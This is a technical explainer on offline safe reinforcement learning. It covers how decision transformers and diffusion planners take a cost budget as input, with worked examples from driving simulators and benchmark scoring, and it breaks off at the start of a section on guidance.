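# Sequence models and diffusion planners that take a cost budget as input in offline safe control

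## Learning from recorded data under a cost budget

Offline safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains controllers on recorded data. A controller is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and picks an action, as the software of a self-driving car does. The recordings show what earlier controllers did, how much they achieved and how much harm they caused. The new controller should achieve as much as possible while keeping harm under a limit. Researchers mostly have robots and vehicles in mind, since letting an unfinished controller practise on a real road is expensive and dangerous.

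In most methods, the engineer fixes the limit before training starts. A smaller family, which dates from 2023, lets the user set the limit when the controller starts running, so one trained model has to adapt its behaviour to different limits. Some of these models are transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. Others are diffusion models, which turn random noise step by step into a complete plan. Users of either kind need to know whether the harm stays within the limit they set, and whether this holds for limits that are new to the model.

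### A car, a reward and a cost

*MetaDrive* (2021) introduced a driving simulator in which the car earns reward at every time step for the distance it covers along its lane, plus a small bonus for speed. At the end of the drive, it receives a further +10 if it reaches its destination or −5 if it crashes or leaves the drivable area. For safety experiments, the simulator also records a cost, which rises by 1 for each time step in which the car is in collision with a vehicle, an obstacle, a pavement or a building. A limit on cost is easier to state and check than a single score combining reward and cost, which would require someone to decide how many metres of progress a collision is worth.

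At time step t, the car is in a state s_t, which here consists of its distance readings to nearby obstacles, its speed and heading, and the route ahead. It takes an action a_t (steering, acceleration, braking) and receives a reward r_t and a cost c_t. The record of one drive, or episode, is a trajectory τ = (s₁, a₁, r₁, c₁, …, s_T, a_T, r_T, c_T), with total reward R(τ) and total cost C(τ). The car chooses its actions using a policy π, which gives a probability to every possible action in each state. The same policy can produce different totals because traffic differs from drive to drive and the policy may itself be random, so we work with the average, or expected, totals E[R] and E[C].

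A constrained Markov decision process packs all this into one mathematical object. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next, the reward and cost functions, and the distribution of starting states. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) With a limit κ on cost, the problem becomes

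$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le \kappa ,$$

where both averages run over the trajectories that π produces.

The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book, which treats a single controller with several objectives, such as low delay and high throughput. The requested budget κ is the total cost per episode that the user allows. If a car incurs a cost of 1 for each time step in collision, κ = 10 allows an average of ten such steps per drive. The realised cost is the total that the policy actually incurs, usually averaged over test episodes.

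### Learning without a second attempt

Ordinary reinforcement learning approaches such a problem by trial and error. The car takes an action, the simulator returns a reward and a cost, and the policy shifts slightly towards whatever worked. With a fixed dataset, the algorithm can't try new actions and observe the results. Suppose every recorded driver braked late at roundabouts. The algorithm may assign early braking a low or high cost, and no new drive will correct the estimate if it is wrong. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this mismatch between the learned policy and the policies behind the data, called distributional shift, as the key challenge of learning offline.

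Cost limits make the difficulty worse. Most offline methods put a price λ on cost and solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] - \kappa\big),$$

raising the price while the estimated cost lies above κ and lowering it while the estimate lies below. Online, the estimate comes from fresh drives with the current policy. Offline, the algorithm has to work it out from the drives of other policies, and the estimate is often biased. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a bias does more damage to cost than to reward. If every policy's reward estimate is too high by the same amount, the best policy still comes out on top. The cost estimate, though, has to stand comparison with a fixed number. Take κ = 10, a true cost of 12 and an estimate of 9: the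 price falls, and the car drives more recklessly although it is already over the limit. An error in the opposite direction produces a needlessly timid car.

Using the multiplier λ also ties the trained policy to one budget, κ. The value at which λ settles depends on κ, and Liu and colleagues warn that changing κ during training can make λ unstable and cause learning to diverge. The trained policy does not take κ as an input, so a new budget requires a new training run. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) gives two cases where this is impractical. In online advertising, each advertiser sets its own budget and the system must respond immediately. In driving, the permitted speed or following distance changes quickly with road conditions.

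One way to handle several budgets is to train a separate policy for each. Lin and colleagues object that a fine grid of budgets takes too much computing, while a coarse one leaves out the budgets in between. Another way is to add the remaining budget to the state. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) did this in *Sauté RL* and drew the starting budget at random, which gave them one policy for a whole set of budgets, but that policy learned by interacting with its environment. Most existing offline methods are still bound to a threshold chosen in advance, according to Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

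### Asking for a result

The models that accept a budget grew out of a different idea, return-conditioned supervised learning, which does away with the price altogether. Its best-known form is the Decision Transformer, which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, built for problems with a reward and no cost limit. The first step is bookkeeping. For every time step of every recorded trajectory, one adds up the reward that followed, from that step to the end:

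$$\hat R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T .$$

This label is the return-to-go. Each trajectory then becomes a repeating sequence of return-to-go, state and action. A transformer receives the most recent K time steps and learns to predict the recorded action at each step, using only the inputs up to and including the state in which that action was taken. Training is ordinary imitation, with a loss that measures how far the predicted action is from the recorded one.

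At run time the future reward is unknown, so the user sets the return-to-go label to a high target. The model takes this target and the starting state and outputs the action that tended to go with such a label in the data. After each step, the program subtracts the reward just received from the target and feeds the remainder back to the model.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a shortest-path problem. Their data consist of random walks on a graph, with a reward of −1 for each step away from the goal and 0 at the goal. Very few walks are efficient as a whole, but some contain efficient stretches by chance, and the return labels identify them. A model trained only on these walks produced optimal paths when it generated the highest possible return at each node.

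It is less clear how far this goes beyond copying. The Decision Transformer paper also compared its model with plain imitation of the best 10, 25 or 40 per cent of the data. On most of the robot-locomotion tasks, the model performed about as well as imitation of whichever subset gave the best results, which suggests that the label mostly selects among recorded behaviours. If so, the model has little to select from when few recordings match the request. The reliability of a budget depends heavily on the dataset's coverage, which is how often it contains trajectories with the requested reward and cost.

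Later work has simplified the design. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* that only the latest return-to-go matters for the next action, and they found that giving the model the whole history of returns-to-go can hurt performance.

### Adding the cost label

The equivalent of the return-to-go for cost is the cost-to-go, the total cost from the current step to the end of the episode, Ĉ_t = c_t + c_{t+1} + … + c_T. Models such as the Constrained Decision Transformer take both as inputs. The example below uses made-up figures for a short drive in which the car clips a traffic cone at the second step and drags it during the third.

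| Step | Reward | Cost | Return-to-go | Cost-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 14 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The first row shows the totals for the whole drive, a reward of 14 and a cost of 2. During training, the model learns to associate the recorded action at step 2 with a future reward of 11 and a future cost of 2, given the state of the road at that step.

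Suppose a user requests a reward of 14 and a cost of 1. If the first step brings a reward of 3 and no cost, the labels for the second step are 11 and 1. The second step brings a reward of 4 and a collision, which leaves 7 and 0, so the car should avoid any further collisions. If it collides again, subtraction gives a cost-to-go of −1. Costs are never negative, so once the car exceeds its budget, the model receives an input unlike any in its training data, unless the programmer has kept the label from falling below zero.

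A second weakness is that the labels reflect luck as well as skill. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes navigation tasks whose random starting layout sometimes leaves a clear path to the goal. An unsafe policy can then finish with high reward and zero cost. Its actions enter the training data with those labels, although they would have led to collisions in most other layouts.

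### Three readings of a budget

The word "budget" has at least three meanings in this literature, and one paper may use more than one of them. In the Constrained Decision Transformer paper, for example, Liu and colleagues explain a return-to-go of 80 with a cost-to-go of 10 as a request for 80 units of reward at a cost of no more than 10. But each recorded trajectory is labeled with the exact cost that followed, and nothing in the label marks it as a maximum.

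Read literally, the cost label is a target, so a perfectly trained model given a budget of 10 would incur a cost of 10. Bai and colleagues criticize the plain method for this reason, since likelihood training rewards matching the cost signal, whereas the constrained problem treats cost as a restriction. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes an asymmetry between the two labels, because missing the return-to-go only lowers performance while exceeding the cost-to-go is a violation. The paper illustrates this in a simplified MetaDrive, where the car earns more reward for going faster and incurs a cost once its velocity exceeds 10. A policy trained only on drives at exactly 10 kept overcorrecting and often broke the limit. When the training data also included slower drives, the policy held a steady speed some margin below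 the limit.

A budget can also be an upper limit on average cost. This is the condition E[C] ≤ κ of the constrained Markov decision process, and Liu et al., Su et al. and Bai et al. all use it as their formal objective. An average cost below κ is acceptable as far as safety is concerned.

The strictest reading of the budget requires C(τ) ≤ κ for every trajectory the policy can produce. Lin and colleagues adopt it because a single violation may be catastrophic in some applications. Sootla and colleagues make the same case with the example of a car, which should stay in its lane always, not just on average. They call this requirement almost-sure safety, meaning that the limit holds with probability one.

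Three hypothetical cars, each given ten test drives and a budget of κ = 10, illustrate the difference. The first incurs a cost of exactly 10 on every drive and satisfies all three readings. The second incurs a cost of 4 on every drive, so it stays within both ceilings but misses the target by 6. The third incurs no cost on nine drives, then spends 100 time steps in collision on the tenth. Its average cost is 10, so it meets the ceiling on average cost and counts as equally safe as the first car under the standard objective.

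*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) mentions two further variants. Chance constraints require the limit to hold with some stated probability, and anytime constraints require it to hold at every step. When costs are never negative, an anytime limit on the running total is no stricter than the same limit on the whole episode's total. Sootla and colleagues explain that accumulated cost cannot fall, so a total that passes the limit stays above it.

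### Scoring a policy against its budget

The most direct measure is the budget gap, realised cost minus requested budget. A positive gap is a violation and a negative one is unused budget. Published results more often give the normalised cost, the ratio of the two. In the form that Liu and colleagues use for their benchmark, it is

$$C_{\text{normalised}} = \frac{C_\pi + \epsilon}{\kappa + \epsilon},$$

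where C_π is the realised cost of policy π, and ε is a positive number that keeps the fraction defined when κ = 0. A policy counts as safe when the mean is at most 1. The ratio makes different budgets comparable, but it conceals their size: a normalised cost of 1.2 is an excess of 2 on a budget of 10 and an excess of 16 on a budget of 80.

The DSRL benchmark (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning) contains more than 75,000 trajectories for 38 simulated tasks in three suites. SafetyGymnasium supplies 21 tasks. In 16, a simple robot reaches goals, presses buttons, pushes objects or drives in circles under safety restrictions, and in the other five, a walking or swimming robot must stay below a speed limit. BulletSafetyGym has eight tasks with shorter episodes, in which a ball, a car, a drone or an ant-like robot runs or circles within a safe region. The nine MetaDrive tasks combine three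 levels of road difficulty with three traffic densities, and their cost covers collisions, leaving the road and speeding. To record many mixtures of reward and cost, Liu and colleagues trained several safe-learning algorithms under rising or falling cost limits and thinned out near-duplicates. For MetaDrive, they varied the aggressiveness of a rule-based driver. The usual budgets are 20, 40 and 80 for SafetyGymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two suites. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same budgets, and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) was still using the benchmark in November 2026.

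A standard DSRL score is an average over the three budgets, three random seeds and 20 test episodes. It is therefore relevant to a limit on average cost but gives little information about single episodes. It can also make a model that does not respond to its budget look safe. For example, suppose a SafetyGymnasium policy has a realised cost of 30 whatever budget the user requests. Its normalised cost is 1.5 at a budget of 20, 0.75 at 40 and about 0.38 at 80. The mean is roughly 0.88, so the policy counts as "safe". The budget gaps of +10, −10 and −50 show that it violates the tightest budget, and they give no sign that the request affected its cost.

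## How transformers are trained to follow a cost budget

The other transformers in this section build on the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) of 2023, which learns to imitate recorded actions given two labels, a return-to-go and a cost-to-go. When Liu and colleagues only added a cost label to the Decision Transformer, the policy could hardly stay within a budget, so they also changed the training data by attaching new labels to some of the recordings. Much of the later work also concerns which labels a recording should carry.

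### From labels to an action

Like the Decision Transformer, CDT receives a window of the last K steps, with K = 10 in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. Each step contributes four items (two labels, a state and an action), except the current step, which has no action yet. The network turns each item into a vector of 128 numbers, called a token, so a full window holds 39 tokens. The tokens then pass through three transformer layers, where each token receives information only from earlier tokens.

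The Decision Transformer outputs a single action. CDT outputs a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution over actions instead:

$$\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(o_t),\, \Sigma_\theta(o_t)\big).$$

Here o_t is the window of tokens, θ is the network's parameters, μ is the mean action and Σ describes the spread around it. For a car, the steering angle might have a mean of 5 degrees to the left and a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the program would draw the actual angle at random from that distribution.

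Training adjusts θ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o) \;-\; w\,H(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o))\big],$$

where the average runs over windows o and recorded actions a from the dataset. The first term is small when the model gives the recorded action a high probability. H is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of how spread out it is, and w ≥ 0 sets how much the spread counts. For an action with one dimension and standard deviation σ, the loss becomes

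$$\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + (1-w)\log\sigma + \text{constant}.$$

When the entropy weight w is 0, the best variance σ² equals the average squared prediction error. When w is between 0 and 1, the entropy term raises the best variance to that error divided by 1 − w, which helps keep the policy from becoming overconfident in its predictions. A weight of 0.1, for example, makes the variance about 11 per cent larger.

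Liu and colleagues defend the random policy with a small example in which three actions bring rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and costs of 0, 0 and 10. The dataset contains only the two harmless actions, and the model wrongly extrapolates that the third is harmless too. A deterministic policy then always takes the third action, at a cost of 10. A policy that picks actions in proportion to their reward takes it half the time, at an average cost of 5. But this advantage depends on the model's mistake. If the deterministic policy had correctly chosen the second action, its cost would have been 0, while the random policy would still have averaged 5. Randomness can therefore lower the cost when the model guesses wrong but raise it in some cases when the model guesses right, and experiments are needed to find out which effect is larger.

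The run-time loop described earlier starts with the requested budget κ as the cost-to-go. After each step, the program computes R̂_{t+1} = R̂_t − r_t and Ĉ_{t+1} = Ĉ_t − c_t.

*CORMA* (2026), a method for handling several constraints at once, still presents this loop as the standard one. The subtraction in the published pseudocode can go below zero, so exceeding the budget produces negative labels, which never occur in training. The loop also needs immediate readings of reward and cost, which Liu and colleagues list among the limitations of CDT. A simulator supplies both, but a real car would have to detect that it had brushed a kerb. If it missed a cost, the label would overstate the remaining budget.

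### Requests that no recording matches

A user naturally wants as much reward as the budget permits, but may not know how much that is. Two functions of the dataset help to make this precise:

$$\mathrm{RF}(\kappa) = \max_{\tau:\, C(\tau) = \kappa} R(\tau), \qquad \mathrm{PF}(\kappa) = \max_{\tau:\, C(\tau) \le \kappa} R(\tau).$$

The reward frontier RF(κ) is the highest recorded reward at a cost of exactly κ, and the Pareto frontier PF(κ) is the highest recorded reward at a cost of κ or less. Liu and colleagues call a request for reward ρ at cost κ infeasible if ρ exceeds RF(κ). The training data then contains no example with this pair of labels. The model may reach the requested reward but exceed the cost budget, or stay within it but earn less reward, and plain imitation does not favour the safer outcome.

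The extra reward available from exceeding the budget varies by task. Liu and colleagues measure it by comparing the best recorded reward within the budget with the best at or above it. In Drone-Run, a simulated drone earns reward for flying fast between two boundaries and incurs a cost for crossing them or breaking a speed limit. At κ = 10, the gap is 28 per cent of the highest return in the dataset. In Car-Run, the same task with a car, it is only half a per cent. Requesting a very high reward therefore matters far more for the drone, whose dataset contains many high-reward trajectories that break the rules.

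The remedy is to manufacture examples of infeasible requests and pair them with safe behaviour. The algorithm repeats four steps before training begins:

1. Draw a cost κ′ at random between the lowest and highest cost in the dataset.
2. Draw a reward ρ′ at random between RF(κ′) and a preset maximum.
3. Find τ*, the trajectory with the highest reward among those that cost κ′ or less.
4. Copy τ*, add ρ′ − R(τ*) to all its return-to-go labels and κ′ − C(τ*) to all its cost-to-go labels, and put the copy into the dataset.

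Suppose the best trajectory with a cost of at most 10 has a reward of 70 and a cost of 6, and the algorithm draws a request for a reward of 90 and a cost of 10. It raises the trajectory's return-to-go labels by 20 and its cost-to-go labels by 4, and leaves the states and actions unchanged.

| Moment in the drive | Recorded return-to-go | Recorded cost-to-go | New return-to-go | New cost-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
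| Start | 70 | 6 | 90 | 10 |
| Midway | 30 | 2 | 50 | 6 |
| After the last step | 0 | 0 | 20 | 4 |

From this copy, the model learns, when asked for (90, 10), to produce a drive that earns 70 and incurs a cost of 6. The label at the end is (20, 4), which is the reward the drive did not earn and the cost it did not use. Adding the same amount at every step also keeps the labels consistent with the run-time loop. By the midpoint, the car has earned 40 and incurred a cost of 4, and subtracting these from (90, 10) gives the (50, 6) in the table.

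If the best drive at a cost of exactly 10 earned only 60, a request for (65, 10) would count as infeasible, even though the drive with a cost of 6 earned more reward at a lower cost than requested. The algorithm would then lower that drive's return-to-go labels by 5. This does no harm, since the user would receive 70 units of reward after requesting 65.

The copies also change the meaning of the cost label. A copy can have a cost-to-go of 10 even though the driver went on to incur only 6. CDT therefore trains on data in which the same cost-to-go can be either the exact future cost or an upper limit on it. The upper limits appear mainly where the requested reward is out of reach.

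### Lucky recordings

Because the algorithm copies the best trajectories, it makes the problem of lucky recordings worse. It may make many copies of a reckless drive that happened to incur no cost, and so teach the model to treat that drive as the safe response to a wide range of requests.

Liu and colleagues try two safeguards. One replaces the single best trajectory with a random draw from its neighbourhood on the reward–cost plane, favouring nearer trajectories. The other divides the plane into a grid and deletes trajectories from sparsely populated cells, on the assumption that lucky results are rare. To test both, the researchers falsified the costs of between 0.1 and 2 per cent of the trajectories in the Drone-Run data, so that some high-cost flights appeared low-cost. The normalised cost stayed between 0.31 and 0.86 with the random draw. With the grid filter, it stayed below 1 until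 2 per cent of the records were false, when it rose to 1.32.

The test has no run without either safeguard, so we can't measure how much they help. The results suggest that CDT can tolerate a small number of misleading records on this task. The grid filter also deleted some ordinary flights, and rarity is weak evidence of luck if skilled drivers are also rare. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the relabelling may still fail on extremely noisy data.

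### Treating the budget as a ceiling

Su and colleagues attribute the asymmetry between the reward and cost labels to the constrained problem, where cost determines which policies are acceptable and reward ranks them. CDT nevertheless gives the network both labels as targets to match. If the user requests a cost of 10, the most relevant recordings are those that cost about 10, and these may be scarce even when the dataset has many drives that cost 3 or 6. This objection applies fully to CDT's original recordings but only partly to its relabelled copies, which already pair low-cost drives with larger budgets.

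The alternative that Su and colleagues propose in 2025 is Boundary-to-Region (B2R), which makes the ceiling the rule for all the training data. It begins with a filter that keeps only the trajectories within the budget:

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{safe}} = \{\tau \in \mathcal{D} : C(\tau) \le \kappa\}.$$

An earlier experiment by Liu and colleagues gives some support to filtering. They removed from two datasets the trajectories that exceeded the cost limit and earned more reward than those at the limit, then trained an ordinary Decision Transformer with no cost input. Filtering reduced its normalised cost from 2.47 to 0.91 on Ant-Run, which uses a four-legged robot, and from 4.69 to 1.03 on Drone-Run. Much of such a model's safety can therefore come from the choice of training examples, even without a cost input.

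After filtering, B2R raises the cost labels of each remaining trajectory so that they start at κ:

$$\hat C'_t = \hat C_t + \big(\kappa - C(\tau)\big).$$

With κ = 10, the method adds 6 to the cost labels of a drive with a total cost of 4, and 10 to those of a drive with no cost. It leaves the return-to-go labels unchanged. Every training example therefore has a cost label of 10 at the start of an episode, and only the return-to-go label distinguishes high-reward drives from low-reward ones.

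A little algebra shows how much this changes the label's content. The original cost-to-go is the total cost of the trajectory minus the cost already incurred, so

$$\hat C'_t = \kappa - (c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_{t-1}).$$

In CDT's original recordings, the cost label depends on what the driver does later, whereas in B2R it shows only how much of the budget is left. The B2R model learns what drivers who stayed within the limit did with that much left, which is the information a controller needs at run time. Unlike CDT, B2R does not create training examples with excessive reward requests. If the best safe drive earned a reward of 70 and the user requests 90, the network still has to extrapolate, though it has no unsafe drives to copy.

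Su and colleagues also tried three other ways of making the labels start at κ. For a drive with a cost of 4 and a budget of 10, they work as follows:

- "Avg" spreads the missing 6 units evenly over all time steps, as if each had cost slightly more.
- "Rand" turns six randomly chosen harmless steps into steps with a cost of 1.
- "Scale" multiplies all the labels by 2.5.

On nine benchmark tasks, the constant shift gave the best balance of reward and cost. Scaling sometimes earned more reward but broke the limit more often. A plausible explanation is that only the shift lowers the training labels by exactly what the program subtracts at run time. Under scaling, a collision in this drive lowers the label by 2.5, but the program subtracts only 1. The averaging method lowers the label at every step, including steps without any cost. Even so, all four methods did better than the same model without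 relabelled costs, so a common starting label seems to matter more than matching the run-time subtraction exactly.

The last ingredient concerns the order of the tokens. A transformer decides how strongly one token should draw on another by taking the dot product of two vectors, a query q and a key k, which by itself ignores where the tokens stand. B2R uses rotary position encoding, which rotates each vector by an angle proportional to its position. If U_m is the rotation for position m, then

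$$(U_m q)\cdot(U_n k) = q\cdot(U_{n-m}k),$$

so the result depends on the distance between the two tokens and not on their absolute positions. Su and colleagues consider this better suited to following a cost label as it changes from step to step.

### One budget or several

The main version of B2R gives up much of CDT's flexibility. κ determines both which trajectories pass the filter and how far their labels move, so a new budget requires a new dataset and a new training run. The trained model still accepts other budgets, but if κ was 10 in training, a budget of 20 is outside the training data. A budget of 5 is closer to the training data because it resembles the situation of a driver who has already spent half the budget, but no training episode started with a budget of 5.

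In an appendix, Su and colleagues describe a version for several budgets. They choose a list of budgets, such as 10, 20 and 40, and apply the filtering and shifting separately for each. They then merge the resulting datasets and train one model on the merged data. A drive with a cost of 6 appears in the merged data three times, with initial labels of 10, 20 and 40. A drive with a cost of 15 appears twice, and one with a cost of 30 appears once, under the largest budget.

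On three tasks, the researchers compared this model with specialists that were each trained for a single budget. The multi-budget model stayed within the budget in eight of the nine combinations of task and budget. It exceeded a budget of 20 on a MetaDrive task with easy roads and light traffic, with a normalised cost of 1.12. The specialist also exceeded the limit in that case, at 1.08. In BallCircle, in which a ball-shaped robot circles inside a safe region, the multi-budget model incurred costs of about 9, 15 and 16 at budgets of 10, 20 and 40, so doubling the budget from 20 to 40 barely changed its cost.

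Such a result is unsurprising, because low-cost drives appear in the training data under every budget and a larger budget only adds further examples. Nothing in the data trains the model to use its full budget. This is harmless for safety, but the requested budget gives only loose control over the realised cost. The test also used the same three budgets as the training, so it does not show how the model would respond to a budget of 30.

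### Weights, values and a cost penalty

Bai and colleagues keep CDT's labels and change the training objective. Their model from 2026, the Return-Cost Regularized Constrained Decision Transformer (RCDT), is a response to datasets with scarce coverage of high reward at low cost. Its loss has three parts,

$$-\sum_{\tau} W_\tau \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t) \;-\; \eta\,\mathbb{E}[Q_r(s,a)] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[Q_c(s,a)].$$

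The imitation term now gives each trajectory a weight,

$$W_\tau = \exp\big(\alpha R(\tau)\big)\cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\gamma\,(c_{\lim} - C(\tau))\big).$$

The exponential gives more weight to trajectories with high reward. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^{−x}), is close to 1 for trajectories whose cost is well below the reference c_lim, equals one half at c_lim and approaches 0 far above it. The constants α and γ set how sharply the weight responds to reward and cost. With α = 2, γ = 0.5, c_lim = 10 and reward measured on a scale from 0 to 1, a drive with a reward of 0.7 and a cost of 4 has a weight of about 3.9. This is about 95 times the weight of a drive with a reward of 0.9 and a cost of 20, which is about 0.04.

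Weights can change a model that already takes reward and cost as labels because real networks share their parameters across all labels. The weights therefore determine where the network fits the data well and where it fits them badly. A network with unlimited data and capacity would learn the same first action for a given pair of labels whatever the weight, since all trajectories with that pair at the first time step have the same totals and hence the same weight. The drawback of weighting is a worse fit at generous budgets. With c_lim at 10, the drives that cost 40 have almost no influence, even though they would be the best guide to a request for 40.

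Q_r is a learned estimate of the reward still to come if the car takes action a in state s and then follows the current policy. A separate network learns to make its estimate at each step equal the reward received plus its estimate at the next step. Subtracting ηQ_r from the loss pushes the policy towards actions with high predicted reward, even if the recorded drivers seldom took them. This lets the policy go beyond imitation, but brings back the risk of wrong predictions about unfamiliar actions.

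A third network learns Q_c, the cost still to come, in the same way. Its influence depends on the coefficient λ, which adapts during training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \beta(\hat J_c - \kappa)\big).$$

Here Ĵ_c is the average of Q_c over the current stretch of trajectory, and β is a small step size, 0.0003 in the experiments. If the estimated cost is 14 and κ is 10, each update raises λ by 0.0012. If the estimate falls below 10, λ shrinks. Essentially, λ is the penalty weight on cost that conventional methods use. CDT had avoided both this weight and its dependence on a learned cost estimate.

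The comparison with κ is also inexact, because Ĵ_c averages the cost still to come over steps throughout the episode, whereas a budget covers the whole episode. A drive that incurs a total cost of 16 at a steady rate has, on average, about 8 still to come. An accurate cost network would therefore output a value below the reference of 10, and λ would fall.

Bai and colleagues set κ to 10 in all their experiments, including the SafetyGymnasium tasks, where they then request budgets of 20, 40 and 80. They describe κ as a "training-time reference level" and point out that the user still chooses the budget through the first cost-to-go label. One trained network does accept any budget without further training, but the penalty in the loss applies the same λ to sequences labelled 80 and 5. While the estimated cost is above 10, training pushes it down even for sequences labelled 80. Once it is below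 10, the penalty weakens, and meeting a budget of 5 depends mainly on the label.

RCDT can therefore run with many budgets, but its training favors some over others. If the model incurs a cost of 15 when given a budget of 80, it has stayed within the budget, but possibly because of the fixed reference used in training rather than the budget it was given. Readers can't tell which from the usual benchmark average.

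### Joining the good parts of different recordings

All these models inherit another weakness from the Decision Transformer. They label each moment in a drive by what happened later in that drive, so a good beginning gets a bad label if the drive ends badly. For example, two drives might start at the same place and pass through the same roundabout.

| Drive | Reward and cost before the roundabout | Reward and cost after it | Total reward and cost |
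|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 0 | 10, 12 | 50, 12 |
| B | 10, 8 | 50, 1 | 60, 9 |
| A, then B | 40, 0 | 50, 1 | 90, 1 |

The best plan is to follow A to the roundabout and B from there on. Researchers call this combination of partial trajectories stitching. Plain imitation has trouble with it because no recording begins with the labels (90, 1). The opening of A is labelled (50, 12), which nobody would request. CDT's relabelling does not help because, for a request of (90, 10), it copies drive B, including its poor first half. B2R with a budget of 10 discards all of drive A, although the first half of A incurred no cost. Su and colleagues leave stitching out of their analysis and note that B2R learns only from complete trajectories within the limit.

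Methods that learn values can stitch, because the value of reaching the roundabout does not depend on which driver reached it. *Q-learning Decision Transformer* (Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodriguez, 2022) combines such values with a transformer for problems with reward alone. It first estimates the value of each state conservatively, so that the estimate tends to be below the true value. Where the estimate is still higher than the recorded return-to-go, the method replaces the label with the estimate. In the example, the label of drive A at the roundabout would rise from 10 to 50. The survey *On Transforming Reinforcement Learning by Transformer* (2022) explains how the rule R̂_t = r_t + R̂_{t+1} then carries the change back to earlier steps, which raises the label at the start of A to 90. The transformer can now learn to associate A's good opening with a high reward.

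In a test with increasingly poor data, Yamagata and colleagues found that the ordinary Decision Transformer never exceeded the best recorded trajectory. The value-learning method did, except where the data already contained the best possible score. Of the three models, only their combined one performed well in all their environments.

A cost limit makes the replacement rule harder to apply, because reward and cost have to come from the same continuation. Suppose a third driver left the roundabout and earned a reward of 60 at a cost of 30. Taking the highest reward would now give the start of A a return-to-go of 100. If the cost label came from the lowest-cost continuation, it would be 1, and the pair (100, 1) would describe an impossible drive. The best continuation may also differ between a budget of 5 and a budget of 40.

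Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Safe Decision Transformer with Learning-based Constraints*, propose the Constrained Q-learning Decision Transformer, which relabels trajectories using learned value functions while weighing safety against total reward. In their experiments, it outperformed several baselines on a variety of offline safe reinforcement learning benchmarks.

When CDT attaches the labels (90, 10) to a drive that earned a reward of 70 at a cost of 6, the drive is a safe fallback for a request that no drive in the data meets. A stitched label, by contrast, is a prediction that the car can achieve the stated reward at the stated cost. If the learned value puts the cost after the roundabout at 1 when it is really 12, the model will learn to choose that route for users with a budget of 1.

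## How diffusion planners are steered by a cost budget

The transformers described so far choose one action at a time. A diffusion planner plans a stretch of the future, such as the next 32 time steps of a drive, carries out the first part, and then plans again. A program can therefore estimate a plan's cost before the car moves. Two planners of this kind accept a budget at run time. Lin and colleagues proposed the first, TREBI (Trajectory-based REal-time Budget Inference), in 2023. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, SDGD (Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion). Both aim at the same ideal distribution of plans, but they use the budget differently during sampling.

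### Turning noise into a plan

Both methods build on Diffuser, which Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*. Diffuser treats a stretch of trajectory as a table of numbers,

$$\tau = \begin{bmatrix} s_0 & s_1 & \dots & s_H \\ a_0 & a_1 & \dots & a_H \end{bmatrix},$$

with one column per time step. For a car, the rows would hold its position, speed, steering angle and so on.

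During training, the algorithm damages recorded tables with random noise and a network learns to undo the damage. If τ⁰ is the clean table and ε is a table of independent draws from a standard bell curve, the version after i of N noise steps is

$$\tau^i = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\,\tau^0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}\,\varepsilon .$$

The number ᾱ_i falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as i grows, so the last version is almost pure noise. Suppose a steering value is 0.5, ᾱ_i is 0.64 and the noise draw is −1. The damaged value is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2. The network receives the damaged table and the step number, and training minimises the error in its guess of the noise:

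$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(\tau^i, i)\big\|^2 .$$

The network could infer little from a single corrupted number alone, but the surrounding columns help because a car's position at one time step limits where it can be at the next.

Planning runs this process backwards. The program fills a table with noise and cleans it in N steps. At each step, it uses the network's guess to compute the mean μ of a normal distribution with covariance Σ, then draws a slightly cleaner table from that distribution. It also overwrites the first state with the car's actual state, so the plan starts where the car is. When the table is clean, the car takes the first planned action, and the program observes the result and plans again from new noise.

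In each cleaning step, the network uses only nearby columns, and repeating the step many times makes the whole plan consistent. The model can therefore stitch together parts of different training trajectories. When Janner and colleagues trained Diffuser only on straight-line trajectories, it produced V-shaped plans by joining two lines where they crossed. Generating all the time steps together also avoids a weakness of step-by-step prediction, in which each error becomes part of the input for the next prediction. In a test by Chen and colleagues, the error from step-by-step generation grew with plan length, and joint generation accumulated less error.

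### Two kinds of guidance

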